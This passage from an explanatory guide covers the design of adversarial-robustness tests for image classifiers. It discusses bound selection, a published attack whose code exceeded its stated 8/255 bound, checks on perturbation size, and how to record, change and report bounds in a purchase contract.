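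Using the index therefore means choosing which bounds matter. An image that withstands very large perturbations raises the average a lot, even if perturbations that large could change its correct label. For example, of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose $L_2$ curves cross, the one trained only against $L_\infty$ perturbations leads by 12 points at the usual bound of 0.5, but its index is 59.5%, slightly below the other's 60.4%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a classifier is strong, and advise users to consider which part matters to them.

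Any curve still leaves three things for the parties to fix.

The norm is chosen before the bound because a classifier's robustness in one norm may not match its robustness in another. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, the curves of error against bound in different norms are stretched copies of one another, but with a curved boundary their shapes can differ. They construct a case in which every point lies at an $L_2$ distance of 1 from a parabola that separates two classes. The $L_2$ curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a single bound, while the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ curves change in several steps. Among the real CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues rank, the one with the highest $L_\infty$ index comes 16th out of 20 in the $L_2$ norm.

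The range of bounds can also change which service has the higher average accuracy. If clean accuracy is 90% for service A and 78% for service B, linear interpolation between the results given earlier gives average accuracies of 67.5% for A and 62.5% for B from 0 to 4/255. From 0 to 8/255, A averages 45% and B about 51%. OpenAI likewise found that too narrow a range can reverse conclusions about robustness. It recommends using the largest range in which people can still recognize the pictures, and checking this on images that fool adversarially trained models, because attacks distort images more against a strong defence.

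The tester still has to choose the attacks, because a measured curve shows only what those attacks found. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack can do well at one bound and badly at another. A bend in the curve may therefore come from the attack rather than the classifier.

A contract also needs a pass-or-fail criterion, such as "at least 50% of images withstand the attacks at 4/255", which refers to one point on the curve. Requiring that the bound at which accuracy falls to 50% be at least 4/255 is the same condition. The parties could instead set a pass mark for the area under the curve, but they would then have to fix a range of bounds, and a service could make up for failures at small bounds with better accuracy at large ones.

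For a closed service, the number of requests needed to produce a curve depends on the attack. The park's two transfer attacks with three substitutes take 60,000 requests per bound, so eight bounds take 480,000 requests, or 40 minutes. HopSkipJump gives its whole curve in one run. Square Attack at eight bounds could take 240 million requests, which is about two weeks at the agreed rate and four times the plan's total allowance. The authority can reasonably ask for curves from the transfer attacks and HopSkipJump, and keep 4/255 as the deciding bound.

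A result at one bound isn't enough to safely estimate results at other bounds. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 40 encoders, which are networks that turn inputs into lists of features, by a measurement taken at one $L_2$ bound. It then compares this ranking with how often inputs that passed at that bound failed at a larger one. Over ten pairs of bounds, the average rank correlation was 0.615, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The measurement is therefore a useful hint about which models will fail on more of these inputs at the larger bound, but it can't replace running the attack there.

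### Published attacks that exceeded their bound

A written bound has no effect if the attack software doesn't enforce it. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the multi-resolution self-ensemble, a defence that processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. That November, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported that an attack with an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero.

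*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this result to perturbations that reached up to 160/255. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. When Fort repeated the attack, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four.

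The attackers acknowledged the error when Fort reported it in December 2024, and later published corrected results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) kept the perturbations within 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the defence was about 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their own corrected attacks reduced these accuracies to about 11% and 14%.

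The defence was much weaker than its developers had claimed, though not as weak as it appeared under the first attack. Fort, who has a stake in the defence, reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, and Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset.

Fort could show that the attack was invalid only because the original paper had stated a norm and a bound. Without them, a perturbation of 160/255 would have looked like just a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that one program save the final images and a second, independent program evaluate them against the original data, so that an error in the attack code can't also affect the check and go unnoticed.

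The park's laboratory could easily make the same mistake. It may run the transfer attacks first and start Square Attack from the altered photographs that failed to fool the service. If the software treats those photographs as originals, two changes of 4/255 can add up to 8/255. The plan should therefore require the laboratory to measure every altered image it submits:

1. Store the original files where the attack software can't overwrite them.
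2. Use a separate program to decode both files and measure the perturbation.
3. For a transfer attack, make this check before sending the image, and don't send it if it fails.
4. For a query attack, log the norm with each request, since label-only attacks also submit images outside the bound, which don't count as successes.
5. Report the largest norm among the successes of each attack.

An image outside the bound counts as a failed attack and stays in the total. Dropping such images would leave the ones that are easier to attack and make the service look weaker than it is.

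When testing its own models, the laboratory can let an attack exceed the bound temporarily. One of the corrected attacks allows perturbations of up to 24/255 for the first 30% of its steps, 16/255 for the next 30% and 8/255 for the rest. The larger early limits help the attack find a promising direction, and the final image is still within the 8/255 bound.

### How to record the bound

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete robustness claim, which states the accuracy, the norm, the bound and the attacker's access to the model. The bound in the example is 0.031, which researchers often write for 8/255. But 0.031 times 255 is about 7.9, so each pixel value in an 8-bit image can change by at most seven steps instead of eight. The plan should give the bound as a fraction of 255 and say that a change of exactly that size is allowed.

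The entry should also include the stage and image size at which the bound applies, the attacks it covers, the reason for choosing it and the date. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to justify any $L_p$ bound they set, and a buyer can ask a laboratory to do the same.

A date doesn't prove that nobody had seen any results, so the entry should also list what each party already knew, such as earlier tests of the same service or the provider's training bound. The laboratory's checks on 100 photographs outside the test set reveal much of the service's curve if they run the service at several bounds. The parties should therefore sign the bound before those checks, and each party then keeps a dated copy.

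### How to change the bound openly

The parties sometimes have good reasons to change the bound. They may discover that the service accepts only JPEG files, or a botanist may find that some altered photographs no longer show the labeled species. The right procedure for changing the bound depends on what the parties have already seen.

| Situation | What the parties do | What the report contains |
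|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen how the service responds to altered images | All three sign the new bound with a date and a reason | The old bound, the new one and the reason |
| Results exist, and the old bound is still valid | They keep the old bound for the decision and may test another as an extra | The agreed result, then the extra one |
| Results exist, and the old bound proves invalid | They withdraw the verdict, and somebody who hasn't seen the results chooses a new bound on written grounds | Both results, and the fault in the old bound |

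Testing the new bound on fresh photographs doesn't solve the problem in the last case. Fresh photographs help when a result may be an accident of the sample, but the robustness curve is mainly a property of the service. If service A scores 70% at 2/255 on one set of photographs, it will score about 70% on another set from the same source, so a person who has seen the first result can choose 2/255 and be confident of the second. Somebody who hasn't seen any results should therefore choose the bound. If no such person is available, the testers should say so in the report and give the results at both bounds equal prominence.

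### How to report extra bounds

The parties can still test other bounds after agreeing on one. The park's second run of the transfer attacks, at 8/255, is part of the signed plan, so its result is a planned addition. If someone suggests a bound after seeing the results, the test at that bound is exploratory, and the report should label it that way and name who asked for it.

Shirian and colleagues set a good example in their study of capped $L_1$ attacks. In an appendix, they repeat their search for the tightest cap with thresholds of 90% and 99% instead of 95%, and state that they did not use any of the additional analyses to select or revise the main results. The stricter threshold moved the median cap to 32/255. This approach shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the threshold without letting the researchers switch to a more convenient one.

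The laboratory should report every extra bound it ran, because two favourable results out of six would mislead. It should also run fixed-bound attacks again at each new value instead of clipping the finished perturbations. The results for the plant service might then look like this, with invented figures:

| $L_\infty$ bound | Attacks | Status | Images that withstand them | Decides the purchase |
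|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | All four | Agreed before the test | 52.4% | Yes |
| 4/255 | Transfer attacks only | Agreed before the test | 61% | No |
| 6/255 | Transfer attacks only | Exploratory, requested by the provider after the results | 50% | No |
| 8/255 | Transfer attacks only | Agreed before the test | 38% | No |

The second row allows a fair comparison with the two rows below it. Without it, a reader would compare 52.4% with 38% and attribute the whole difference to the bound, even though the 52.4% comes from four attacks and the 38% from two.
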